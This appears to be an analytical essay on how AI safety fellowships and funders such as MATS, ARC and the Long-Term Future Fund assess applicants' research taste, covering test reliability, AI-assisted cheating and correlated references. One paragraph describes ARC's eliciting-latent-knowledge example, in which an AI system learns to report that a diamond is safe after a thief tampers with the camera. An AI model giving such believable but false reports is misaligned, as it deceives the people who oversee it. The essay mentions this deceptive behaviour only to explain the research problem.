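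MATS suggests cutting the test to one part to save applicants' time. The first part predicted ranking as well as the whole test did, so this seems sensible for MATS. But it would lower the test's reliability to about 0.64, which matters more to a funder who would base a decision on one person's score.

The ranking rates measure how well the test agreed with the streams' choices, not whether high scorers did better research. Some of the agreement is probably circular, since the streams had asked for the test and could consider the results. Mentors may also prefer people who assess a research direction as they would, so an applicant with an unusual but correct objection could do badly with both graders and mentors.

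It is also hard to decide which answers are right. In Baig and colleagues' study, safety researchers' agreement about proposals was mostly close to chance. A test can avoid some of that disagreement by asking about definite flaws, such as an experiment that would give the same result whether or not the hypothesis was true. Recognising such flaws is part of research taste, but responding to a direction someone else proposed is easier than finding a good one among all the things the applicant could study.

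MATS does not seem to have published a comparison of test scores with mentors' evaluations of the summer fellows, although it should now have the data. Streams ranked 103 of the people who took the test, so perhaps several dozen became fellows. With 60 fellows, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.5, so even a fairly strong relationship would be hard to estimate precisely. Independent ratings of the problems fellows chose for themselves would again be a better outcome measure.

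In the same cohort, 82 applicants, most of them on the policy and governance tracks, took a MATS writing test that did not predict even the streams' choices. MATS states that ranked applicants scored visibly higher, but its table gives an average of 3.2 and a median of 3.5 for both ranked and unranked applicants. These results don't show that the test has any value, though with only 16 ranked applicants, they don't rule it out.

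### A five-hour take-home test

Megastream, a MATS stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together, gave some applicants a much longer test, a five-hour research-engineering task. It reviewed about 600 applicants and sent the task to somewhere between 80 and 112 of them. Eighty-seven people completed it.

Megastream designed the task independently of MATS's grading, so it was a rare outside check on the composite score. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a rank correlation of only 0.05 between the composite and task scores, but with a wide margin of error. With 87 people, a true correlation of 0.2 would fail to reach statistical significance slightly more than half the time.

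The parts of the composite predicted the take-home score little better. The correlations were 0.15 for both the software engineering grade and the CodeSignal score, 0.05 for machine learning engineering, and −0.17 for mathematics. When MATS instead compared people above and below the median take-home score, the mathematics result was statistically significant, and stronger mathematicians tended to do worse. Selecting on a mix of strengths could again explain this, if Megastream invited people with weaker engineering because their mathematics was strong. It could also be luck, since MATS tested seven predictors in two ways.

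The take-home influenced Megastream's decisions. The six people who received offers had an average score of 31.8, compared with 22.2 for the 80 whom Megastream rejected after the test. But other mentors evidently wanted some of those 80. Of them, 29% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 19% of all the applicants the streams could see.

This is a reason for funders to be careful when reusing another organisation's test result. A low score on a research-engineering task may justify rejecting someone for a team at an AI company, but it is a poor reason to refuse a grant for conceptual research. A high score doesn't show that the person would choose a good problem, since the employer chose the task. A five-hour task can at least show whether someone checks surprising results and drops a failing approach, if the evaluator reads the work and not just the score.

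### What a score means when AI can take the test

The 24 people whom MATS flagged for AI misuse averaged 64.2 on the research-taste test, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4, so someone who relied on AI could apparently match the best honest applicants. MATS may have been more likely to notice AI use in polished, high-scoring answers, so the average for everyone who used AI could be lower.

Streams ranked only 3 of the 24, and MATS takes this as a sign that they did not rely on the score alone when there was evidence of cheating. Streams could do this only for the people MATS caught. Suppose MATS caught half of those who cheated, and the 24 it missed scored as well as the 24 it caught. Most of those it missed would then be in the top tier and could make up more than a third of its 55 members. A funder who saw an excellent score could not tell whether it reflected the applicant's own judgment.

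Applicants also use AI to write the rest of their applications. For summer 2026, MATS ran their written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). It flagged about 51% of answers on technical governance, 33% to 38% of those on the empirical track, and 7% to 12% of the writing samples that some applicants submitted, perhaps because many had written these earlier for another purpose.

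Pangram also flagged as AI-written 22% of the explanations that applicants gave for their top three AI risks. Streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants with flagged explanations and 9.7% of those whose explanations Pangram judged to be human. MATS can't tell whether reviewers penalised AI-written text or whether the people who submitted it were weaker applicants. Most of the gap seems to have arisen before the streams saw any applicants, because among those they did see, a flag barely predicted who would go unranked (AUC 0.55, where 0.5 is chance).

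Detectors also make mistakes, and Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, explain that users need to know two error rates: how often a detector mistakes AI-generated text for human writing, and how often it flags text that a person wrote. If 1,400 applicants for a cohort of about 120 places wrote their own answers and the detector wrongly flagged 2% of them, 28 honest applicants would come under suspicion. MATS warns that false flags may be more common for non-native English speakers who use AI to edit their writing.

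### How the rules changed during 2026

In May 2026, MATS recommended making its policy on AI use more explicit, because applicants who submitted AI-written text already seemed to be doing worse, though they hadn't been clearly warned. Its rules for the winter 2027 cohort, which took applications in August and September 2026, are much clearer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* bars applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it. MATS monitors for AI use and may disqualify applicants who break this rule.

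The tests seem to have changed less. MATS did not drop coding tests altogether after its own analysis, since at least one applicant to its autumn 2026 cohort still took one. Its new residency programme will give shortlisted applicants either an interview or a paid work test in December 2026, depending on their research area. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school that advertises the Anthropic Fellows Program, lists strong Python programming as the program's main technical requirement and says applicants need no PhD, machine learning experience or published papers.

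Outside alignment, FABRIC's *Application process 2026* is more permissive. FABRIC, which runs camps, lets applicants use language models if they name the model and explain how they used it, but it doesn't expect a model to give interesting answers and prefers to read people's own writing.

A ban on AI use is easy to understand and makes honest applicants' answers more informative. But it gives an advantage to people who break the rule without being caught, and a test taken alone at home is hard to police. Asking applicants to disclose AI use has a similar weakness, because those who expect to lose marks for it have a reason to hide it.

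Another option is to let all applicants use AI and set a task that still requires their own judgment to answer well. This would be closer to how many researchers now work. An evaluator could supply six AI-written proposals and ask which one deserves three months of work and what result would change the applicant's mind. The evaluator would first have to run the task through several AI models, since a task on which a model alone gets top marks can't distinguish between applicants. The evaluator would also have to repeat this check every round, because newer models may do well on tasks that earlier ones could not.

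A funder with few applicants can avoid much of this problem by discussing the answers with them. A 20-minute call could cover why the applicant rejected the second-best option, which assumption worries them most, and what they would do if the first experiment failed. If the funder asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers before looking at references, the call becomes a short structured interview, the method with the highest revised estimate in the hiring research. Applicants who took their answers from an AI system would probably struggle with the follow-up questions. The call makes the test less anonymous, but the funder can reduce the harm by marking the written answers first, with the names hidden.

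## Trial projects and small first grants

In a trial project, a person does research for anything from a weekend to several months while an evaluator judges the work. The person picks a question or reshapes one that somebody else proposed, runs into unexpected results and has to decide when to stop. A timed test, by contrast, supplies the question, as MATS did when it had applicants assess one hypothetical research direction.

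Suppose an applicant wants to detect a language model's false answers from its internal activity, but finds on the second day that the model rarely gives false answers in their experiment. They could keep adjusting the prompts, investigate why the answers are so accurate, or drop the question. If they log such decisions, an evaluator can see directly how they choose problems, including the bad ideas that never appear on a publication list.

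A project is much weaker evidence of a researcher's taste when a mentor supplies the question. According to MATS, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations pitched dozens of projects at the start of Megastream's summer 2026 programme. Fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and each project's primary mentor then made the main decisions at key milestones. How a fellow chose among the pitches reveals something about their taste, but experienced researchers had presumably already removed most of the bad options. Arthur Conmy, a mentor, writes on the same MATS page that he finds it easier to steer projects than to teach someone to work fast from scratch, so his fellows' projects may partly reflect his own choices.

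### Neel Nanda's selection process

Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and selects fellows for his MATS stream mainly by having them do research. Nanda describes the stages of a 2025 round:

1. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They send a write-up and a summary of what they learned, with up to two extra hours for the summary.
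2. About 32 people join a paid five-week online training phase. They prepare part-time for three weeks, then spend two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs.
3. About eight people, whom Nanda picks largely on their sprint projects, join him for 12 weeks in person. They write papers in pairs, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week.

*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced a training phase and a research phase of the same size for the following round.

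In Nanda's ideal application, the applicant identifies a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, explains the results clearly, and teaches him something new. Besides taste, he looks for technical skill, scepticism and pragmatism. He wants the most promising people rather than those with the strongest credentials. Five of his eight fellows in one cohort had little prior experience with mechanistic interpretability. He reports that they did very well, although he was judging people he had selected himself.

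Nanda also says the process is "super noisy", and it doesn't fully separate good problem choice from agreement with him. He publishes a long list of problems that interest him and is more excited by applications that match his interests. He has become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering neural networks, so an applicant with an excellent idea for doing that would probably start at a disadvantage. Favoring his own interests is reasonable for a mentor who has to supervise the work, but a funder who wants to use the result should find out whether the applicant took the question from Nanda's list.

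The later stages may reveal less about problem choice than the first application does. Two people share the decisions in the sprint, so a funder would have to ask each of them who proposed what. Nanda describes his main role in the research phase as lending fellows his research taste, including helping them choose a problem and abandon dead ends. The finished paper will usually be more impressive than the 12-hour write-up, but the write-up may be better evidence of what the fellow would do alone.

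Nanda recommends using AI tools throughout, because he wants to see how well people do research with the tools they would actually use. An evaluator can therefore learn more from why an applicant chose the question and how they interpreted the results than from whether the code works.

### Trainees who failed the central screen

Twenty-three of Nanda's trainees also went through MATS's general admissions for summer 2026, so MATS could compare the two procedures. Fourteen failed the composite-score screen, but streams still ranked eight of them.

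| Group | People | Average composite | Ranked by at least one stream | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's trainees who passed the screen | 9 | 2.87 | 56% | 27% to 81% |
| Nanda's trainees who failed it | 14 | 2.12 | 57% | 33% to 79% |
| All empirical-track applicants whom streams could see | 791 | 2.46 | 19% | 16% to 21% |

Nanda's trainees did about equally well whether or not they had passed the screen, and about three times as well as the average applicant the streams saw. This might suggest that a research task can reveal talent the composite misses. But MATS notes that the rankings may include Nanda's own, in which case the result partly reflects Nanda wanting people he had already selected. MATS kept his process in its analyses of the whole applicant pool.

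Streams ranked 13 of the 23 trainees. If Nanda ranked only the eight or so people he had places for, other streams must have ranked at least five. But he may have ranked more, and all eight people who failed the screen could have been his choices. Conmy also planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda didn't take. Conmy is a former fellow of Nanda's and has worked on his team, so his interest in a trainee would not be a fully independent second opinion.

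The figures therefore show that the two procedures disagreed, but not which one was right. The composite depends heavily on past experience and technical skills, while Nanda's task depends on what someone can produce in a few days. An applicant with a thin CV could easily fail the composite and pass Nanda's task, either because they have good judgment or because they happen to share Nanda's interests.

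The bar was itself a composite score, so MATS's conclusion that the composite correctly identified the 14 as below the bar shows only that they had low composites. Readers can't check MATS's claim that the 14 were not borderline cases, because its page gives the cut-off as 0.00, far below their average of 2.12. A fairer comparison would at least leave out Nanda's own rankings.

### How long a trial should last

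People interviewed by MATS Research in late 2025 often found three months too short to identify independent researchers. Some organisations still suggested four-week trials purely to assess potential hires. MATS Research reports that these trials would let them screen four to five times as many candidates, though they would produce less research. Only three four-week trials fit into twelve weeks, so the rest of the increase would have to come from taking more people at once.

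Four weeks may be enough for an employer with an established agenda, but a funder of independent work has a harder question to answer.

Suppose the funder can pay for 10 long trials or 40 short ones, and will then back the two people who score best. On average, the best two of 10 will score about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 40 about 1.95. Multiplying each figure by that type of trial's correlation with taste gives the expected taste of the people the funder backs. So the short trials find better people on average if their correlation with taste is at least about two thirds of the long trials'. If the long trials' correlation is 0.5, the short trials need one of about 0.33.

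Four-week trials might be too short to show how well an applicant chooses problems. An applicant may not discover until week six that a question was a bad one, and someone who has to show results by week four has good reason to choose a safe question. Longer trials don't help if the question is assigned, because a fellow who spends 12 weeks on it makes no major choice of problem. A funder could get more evidence by asking applicants to briefly investigate two or three questions of their own, then paying for a longer period on whichever one they think deserves it.

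MATS hasn't lengthened its main programme in response to the interviews. The autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks, and MATS has scheduled the winter 2027 cohort for about twelve. Anyone who wants to observe a fellow for longer has to rely on the extension.

### An open contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical alignment research, ran a contest, open to anyone, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). This is the problem of getting an AI system to answer honestly about things it knows but people can't check. In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief may tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place after the theft. A system that has learned to give answers people believe would then report that the diamond is safe.

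ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to propose a training strategy that could handle every counterexample ARC had described. ARC would pay $5,000 for any strategy that met this standard, and up to $50,000 for one it had not considered, if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

The contest was unusually accessible to people without connections. ARC invited people to ask basic questions in public and offered comments on rough outlines. Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. The counterexamples also gave judges something more definite to assess than whether a proposal seemed interesting.

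According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Several entries contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

That convergence is hard to interpret, because someone who independently reaches the same idea as experts may have good judgment, or the idea may just be the obvious first attempt. ARC also warned that failing to win "isn't a consistent signal" of a proposal's value, and said its standards had varied slightly between the two halves of the contest. So a funder had good reason to look more closely at someone who won a prize, but could infer little about someone who didn't.

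ARC chose the problem, so even a brilliant entry was evidence of how well the entrant could find an approach and anticipate its failures, not of how well they could choose what to study. A contest could test problem choice by asking entrants to propose and defend a question, but the judges could then no longer use the counterexamples as a standard. They would have to rate proposals, and safety researchers tend to disagree on those ratings.

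### Small grants and renewals

A funder can also treat a small first grant as a trial for a larger one. In 2019 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended supporting a researcher who wanted to study AI forecasting and strategy independently. The manager had read only a little of the researcher's work, but planned to spend much longer if the researcher applied again after six months, reading the results and finding out how the researcher had chosen the questions. That second review would be close to an ideal test of problem choice, because the researcher would have made real decisions without a supervisor.

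Small grants also let funders take chances on people they know little about. In the same round, the fund's smallest grant was $10,000 for self-study in machine learning and AI safety. The manager was less confident in it than in any of their other recommendations, but was comfortable checking it less because the amount was small.

Getting a first grant can still depend on who knows the applicant. The same manager backed a PhD student whose way of working they admired but whose research direction they doubted. The manager would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none if trusted alignment researchers hadn't been enthusiastic about the student's work.

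Later funders should be careful about what they infer from whether a grant was renewed. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and estimated that 28% of its earlier grants that year would have missed the new bar. In 2023 it put on hold about 40% of the grants that cleared its bar. A person whose funding ended then may have done good work but applied when money was short. The fund also said in 2023 that it had little data on how people fared several years after self-study grants, so nobody knew how well its first grants worked as trials.

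The MATS extension is a larger and more regular version of staged funding. MATS admits fellows based on mentor evaluations and its own review of their proposed research. Fellows receive six months of funding by default and can later apply for six more. At $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing, the first six months cost about $94,000 per fellow, more than twice the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant.

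About 80% of MATS fellows who apply for the extension get in, so acceptance is only weak evidence that someone stands out. If MATS's judgments of applicants followed a bell curve, those it accepted would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean for all extension applicants, and those it rejected about 1.4 below. A rejection is more informative, though it may partly reflect a poor match with the mentor. In 2024, according to MATS, fellows also needed money from the Long-Term Future Fund to continue, so a separate organisation also influenced who continued, but MATS now arranges the funding itself.

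Most extension fellows in earlier MATS cohorts continued their existing projects, so a funder considering someone who has spent nine months there should ask whether that person ever had to choose a new question.

### Whether a first grant becomes a credential

Staged funding works as a trial only if the second funding decision depends on what the person did with the first grant. The first grant might instead become a credential, so that a lucky applicant keeps winning grants while an equally good one gives up.

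Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, tested this with a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. The programme funded everyone above a fixed line in the review rankings and nobody below it. Applicants just above and just below the line had nearly identical scores, so large differences in their later careers were probably due to the grant.

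| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, applicants just above the funding line had received about €180,000 more in later funding than those just below it, not counting the first grant. But Bol and colleagues found no such difference between the two groups in publications, citations or a combined measure of the two. Winning the first grant seems to have helped people's careers without measurably improving their research output.

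Part of the winners' advantage came from applying more often. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44% of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of those who had just missed out. If applying more often had been the only difference, the winners' overall success rate would have been about 15% instead of 26%. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier award, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

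The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 14 programmes from six funders in Europe and North America. Near the funding line, 20% of funded applicants later won another grant, compared with 18% of unfunded ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Funded applicants were more likely to apply again, but their earlier success did not seem to raise their review scores. Most of these programmes lacked an exact cut-off, and the study tracked each applicant within only one funder, so it missed anyone funded elsewhere.

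A $10,000 alignment grant is also much less prestigious than the Dutch award. But alignment has few funders, and an applicant with a short record may have little else to put on a CV, so the credential could still matter. A second funder can reduce this problem by judging the work and giving little weight to the first grant.

Rejected applicants also need a reason to try again. Bol and colleagues suggest telling them how close they came to the funding line. An alignment fund could also invite people who just missed out to reapply, and compare their later work with that of the people it funded.

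### What trials cost applicants

Nanda's application takes at least a day and a half of work, and applicants receive a stipend only if they reach the training phase. If 500 people applied (an invented number) and spent 15 hours each, they would together spend about four working years competing for 32 places. Even a much smaller group would spend far more hours applying than a mentor could spend reading the results.

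Nanda recognises the burden and has tried to make the task useful to people he rejects. Some have told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue research, though people who regretted spending the time may be less likely to write to him. In one cohort, he also helped eight to ten people who missed the final stage turn their sprint projects into papers.

The standard MATS route also takes time. For winter 2027, MATS told applicants to allow a few hours for the first form. Those who reached the empirical work test faced a coding assessment of three to five hours, and mentors could then add their own tests. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. That is fair to people who were unlucky, but it favours those who have time to keep applying, since someone with a 10% chance in each round has a 27% chance of getting in within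 three rounds.

Unpaid trials favour people with savings, flexible jobs and no one to look after. Nanda lets applicants prepare for as long as they like before the 12 hours begin. A student with a free summer could spend two months learning the methods, while a parent with a full-time job might have four hours a week for both preparation and the project. If the student's project is better, the evaluator can't easily tell how much of the difference is due to taste.

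Paying people helps, but doesn't remove the problem. On an older page, MATS promised $4,800 to people who completed Nanda's training phase and went no further. The phase still includes two full-time weeks, so someone with a job would have to take leave. The Long-Term Future Fund often offered new grantees about 70% of what it expected them to earn in industry. At that rate, someone who could earn $150,000 a year would give up about $22,500 over a six-month trial grant, with no promise of renewal.

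A funder can reduce the work involved in trial projects by first asking for a two-page proposal or an account of past decisions, then requesting a project only from people it is seriously considering. It can pay for any work that takes longer than a day and let applicants spread the hours over several weeks. It can also ask how much time each person had to prepare and take that into account when comparing results.

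## When several signals repeat one opinion

Suppose an applicant for a first grant has a place at MATS, strong praise from a mentor there, a co-authored workshop paper and a LessWrong post with 150 karma. The same mentor picked the applicant for the fellowship, suggested the paper's question, and shared the post with colleagues who upvoted it. If the mentor misjudged the applicant at the start, all four signals may reflect that mistake.

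The workshop's reviewers and the post's other readers still formed their own views of the work. But the mentor had shaped it, so they had little way of knowing what the applicant would have chosen alone. The funder may therefore have only the mentor's opinion of how well the applicant chooses problems.

### Counting independent opinions

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent signals a set of overlapping ones is worth:

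effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of signals and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. A signal's error is the part of it that doesn't reflect taste. When a funder averages several signals, independent errors partly cancel, but much less cancels if the errors have a common cause. With four signals and *r* = 0.7, the effective number is 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.7), or about 1.3. More signals of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

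The formula assumes that the errors are all about equally large and equally correlated. Its *r* describes only the correlation between errors. If four signals agree because the applicant is excellent, their agreement is useful.

Nobody has measured *r* for alignment applicants, but 0.7 is plausible for signals that depend heavily on social visibility. The signal in the earlier example has a weight of 0.3 on taste and 0.8 on visibility. If two such signals share nothing else, their errors have a correlation of 0.70. Averaging four of them raises the correlation with taste only from 0.30 to 0.34, whereas four signals with independent errors would reach 0.53. The average's correlation with visibility rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so the funder mostly gets a better measure of how well known the applicant is.

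Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that there is often a remarkably low limit on how much information dependent sources can provide. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts whose opinions overlap because they share information, which is close to a funder's situation.

AI systems provide a recent example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent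 judges of similar accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. Human annotators were more independent by the same measure, but alignment mentors and funders talk to one another far more than paid annotators do.

A funder can now get a dozen AI reviews of a proposal cheaply. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) argues that organisations doing this need a way to tell whether the evaluators have distinct grounds for their views. The same applies to human evaluators. For each signal, a funder can ask who formed the opinion and what that person had seen.

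### MATS's chain of trust

Several people's judgments contribute to a MATS place, but many of those judgments are about the mentor. MATS calls its system a "chain of trust": staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. For winter 2024–25 it worked like this:

1. Staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The 12 included people from AI safety non-profits, company safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers.
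2. Eighty-seven researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows between them. MATS expected to accept 80.
3. Advisors rated the prospective mentors from 1 to 10, mostly in their own fields. They could also say how confident they were, and they had to flag conflicts of interest. The median applicant received ratings from four advisors.
4. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted applicants rated 7 or higher. It also chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset possible biases among the advisors.
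5. Mentors chose their fellows, and MATS ended up with 77.

If a former fellow applies for a grant with a reference from their mentor, the funder sees the mentor's opinion twice. The advisors' ratings are still useful because they show that knowledgeable people respect the mentor, but the advisors never assessed the fellow.

The chain also affects which problems newcomers can work on. MATS accepted 11 of the 18 prospective mentors in oversight and control, but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability. Six advisors worked on each area, so the mix of advisors doesn't obviously explain the gap, and the interpretability applicants may have been weaker. Either way, a newcomer with an excellent interpretability idea had fewer mentors to apply to. MATS also made an exception for one mentor who came forward late, because that person was very prominent in the field.

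Some people have more than one role in the chain. Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris and Marius Hobbhahn were all advisors that winter, and MATS also listed them as mentors when it advertised a later cohort. MATS ignored any ratings that advisors gave themselves. Hobbhahn and MATS's chief executive, Ryan Kidd, have also had money to give away through Manifund. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the people involved may be the best available judges. But an applicant could get a fellowship place, a reference and a grant from one person, or from two people who work closely together.

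#### The case for the chain, and an objection

MATS justifies the chain by arguing that its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they should rely on people who are. It also wanted advisors with a range of perspectives, including on governance and security. This is a good argument for having advisors choose mentors, because if staff had made all the choices themselves, fewer people with less expertise would have decided which research to support.

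A commenter on MATS's post objected that outsiders couldn't check the chain. MATS had published how many advisors worked in each field, but the commenter thought such facts revealed little about the advisors' judgment and that naming them would create accountability. MATS replied that it had promised the advisors anonymity so they could rate people honestly without fear of reprisal, as in anonymous peer review. The commenter then suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named, as SFF does.

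MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisors, along with five more who joined for summer 2025. A funder can use the names to check whether an advisor is also one of its own sources. But the names don't show who rated whom or how often the advisors disagreed, so an outsider can't tell whether a mentor was chosen on the basis of four independent assessments or a reputation that all four advisors had heard about.

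#### What has changed since

The summer 2026 cohort was the first in which mentors made their choices after the full central review. For winter 2027, MATS also gives empirical-track applicants one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, and a matching process combines mentors' rankings with applicants' preferences.

Mentors, not MATS staff, still have the final say on who gets selected, as Kidd said in a public discussion in 2026. He explained that mentors are unpaid volunteers, that the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants, and that MATS can't make them take people they don't want.

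The central review does seem to add a partly separate opinion. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that each ranked at least five people, and reports a median correlation of only about 0.2 between a stream's ordering and the composite score. This suggests that mentors' orderings of their favourite applicants generally had little to do with the composite. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, and MATS concludes that streams vary substantially in how closely they follow the composite. But all but one of the streams ranked 13 people or fewer, so chance alone would produce about as much variation.

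### Whether weak signals add up

Signals from separate sources should be more useful together than four signals from one mentor. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* tests this by counting, for each of the 791 empirical-track applicants whom streams could see, how many of five scores were above the median. The scores were the composite, the coding test, the research-taste test, agreement with MATS's ordering of AI risks, and the number of AI safety activities.

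| Scores above the median | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 195 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 246 | 17.1% |
| 3 | 161 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 74 | 36.5% |
| 5 | 24 | 66.7% |

Applicants with five high scores were ranked far more often than those with none, but only 24 had all five. Across all 791 applicants, the number of high scores predicted who would be ranked about as well as the composite alone (AUC 0.680 versus 0.678).

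Overlap between the signals is probably not the main reason, because the numbers in MATS's table imply an average correlation of only about 0.1 between being above the median on one score and on another. A likelier reason is that the count treats all five scores as equally useful, although the number of activities predicts almost nothing. The count also gives someone just above the median the same credit as someone at the top.

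Missing scores make the result harder to interpret, because only about half of the applicants took the research-taste test and the rest could not reach a count of five. Streams ranked 26% of those who took the test and 11% of those who didn't, so part of the count's apparent value may come from whether applicants took the test.

Among applicants whose scores disagreed, streams ranked 16.5% of the 188 people who had a high composite but at most one other high score, and 18.2% of the 170 people who had a low composite but at least two other high scores. MATS describes the first group as still likely to be ranked and the second as having a small chance, but the two groups were ranked at about the same rate. Other high scores may therefore make up for a low composite.

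MATS also tried adding each signal to the composite at its full value instead of as a yes or no. The first part of the research-taste test raised the AUC the most, by 0.051 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.104). Agreement with the risk ordering added 0.028 (−0.006 to 0.062), and the number of AI safety activities added nothing. MATS concludes that no single signal substantially improves on the composite. But the data are consistent with a useful gain from the taste test, and MATS could check for one by repeating the comparison in another cohort.

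References showed clearer signs of duplication. In an earlier cohort, having a referee at an AI safety organisation added no information beyond the central reviewers' scores, so a funder who gave credit for both would probably count the same information twice.

MATS recommends showing the count to the mentors who review applications. This could make their opinions less independent, because a mentor who sees "four out of five" before reading an application may look for reasons to agree. It would be better to show the count after the mentor has recorded a first impression. All these tests use being ranked as the outcome, so they don't show whether any combination of signals identifies people who choose better problems.

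### How funders can repeat a mistake

Funders can also repeat one another's opinions. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, each funder's own assessment is right 70% of the time, and funders decide one after another, seeing earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. If the first two funders reject an applicant, a third who likes the applicant should still reject them, because two assessments outweigh one. Every later funder faces the same choice, so their own assessments no longer affect their decisions.

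If funders follow their own assessment whenever earlier decisions are evenly split, about 16% of strong applicants will eventually be rejected every time they apply, and the same share of weak applicants will eventually be accepted every time, however many funders there are.

If five funders decide independently, all five would reject a strong applicant only about 0.2% of the time, but at least one would fund a weak applicant 83% of the time. Lewars (2026) discusses this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, in *two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*. When any one funder can act alone, a harmful project needs only one funder's support. This is a serious concern for projects that could do damage, and funders should consult each other before anyone funds them. For six months of independent study, the main loss from a mistake is usually the money.

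Real funders rarely see one another's rejections, so copying probably does more to keep early winners funded than to keep early losers out. SFF's 2024 process gave later evaluators a reason to pay attention to earlier grants. About 40 people each had a budget for quick early grants, and a group of recommenders later assessed applications for the main round. Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* explains that recommenders could consider applications without an early grant but didn't have to. One applicant liked the system, partly because an early grant signals to recommenders that "someone knowledgeable already vetted you" (*What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, 2026).

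An early grant is informative, and busy recommenders are right to use it. But one participant in a public discussion of SFF pointed out that people who make early grants have an incentive to predict what recommenders will favour. If recommenders then treat the grant as independent support, each group is partly relying on the other's opinion.

Coefficient Giving's size creates a similar risk. The lists of recommended grants it prepares save other donors a lot of work, but three donors who use the same list may be acting on a single assessment. Lewars thinks smaller organisations usually follow the dominant funder's judgment, and has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, as someone who advises donors and runs a fund. The evidence is also anecdotal and mostly concerns organisations, so it doesn't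 show how often funders copy one another's decisions about individual researchers.

The Dutch grant study is better evidence that an early decision can persist, though the effect was smaller in other countries' programmes. A later funder can reduce this risk by asking the earlier funder what it learned about the applicant. If the earlier funder learned only what the same mentor said in a phone call, its grant adds almost no new evidence.

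### Getting separate opinions

One remedy is to score proposals with the names of the applicant, mentor and host organisation hidden, before reading the references. Huber and colleagues' experiment showed that a famous name can strongly sway reviewers. That doesn't prove that reviewers choose better when names are hidden, but their mistakes are less likely to match those of people who know the applicant's reputation. Hiding names won't help if the mentor supplied the idea, so a funder could also ask for a short proposal on a question the mentor had no part in.

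Another remedy is to find a referee outside the applicant's circle. Suppose a funder has three references whose errors correlate at 0.7, which makes them worth 1.25 independent ones. A fourth from the same circle would raise that to only 1.29. A fourth with unrelated errors would raise it to 2.25, if the funder gave that reference nearly half the total weight. If the outsider knew less about the applicant and their errors had twice the variance, the total would still be 1.75.

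The outsider could be a former physics supervisor who remembers which projects the applicant proposed and dropped. Even a supervisor who knows nothing about alignment could describe how the applicant decides what to work on. A funder can also send one piece of the applicant's work to a researcher who has never met the applicant or the mentor. These figures depend on the outsider's errors being independent, and they may not be, since Kohli found that models from different developers still made many of the same mistakes.

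Evaluators can also record their scores before they see anyone else's. The randomised experiments on comment voting showed that a single visible vote can change later ones, at least on some sites. Discussion may not correct for this influence, since in Baig and colleagues' study, talking with a partner did not bring researchers' judgements closer to those of colleagues outside the conversation.

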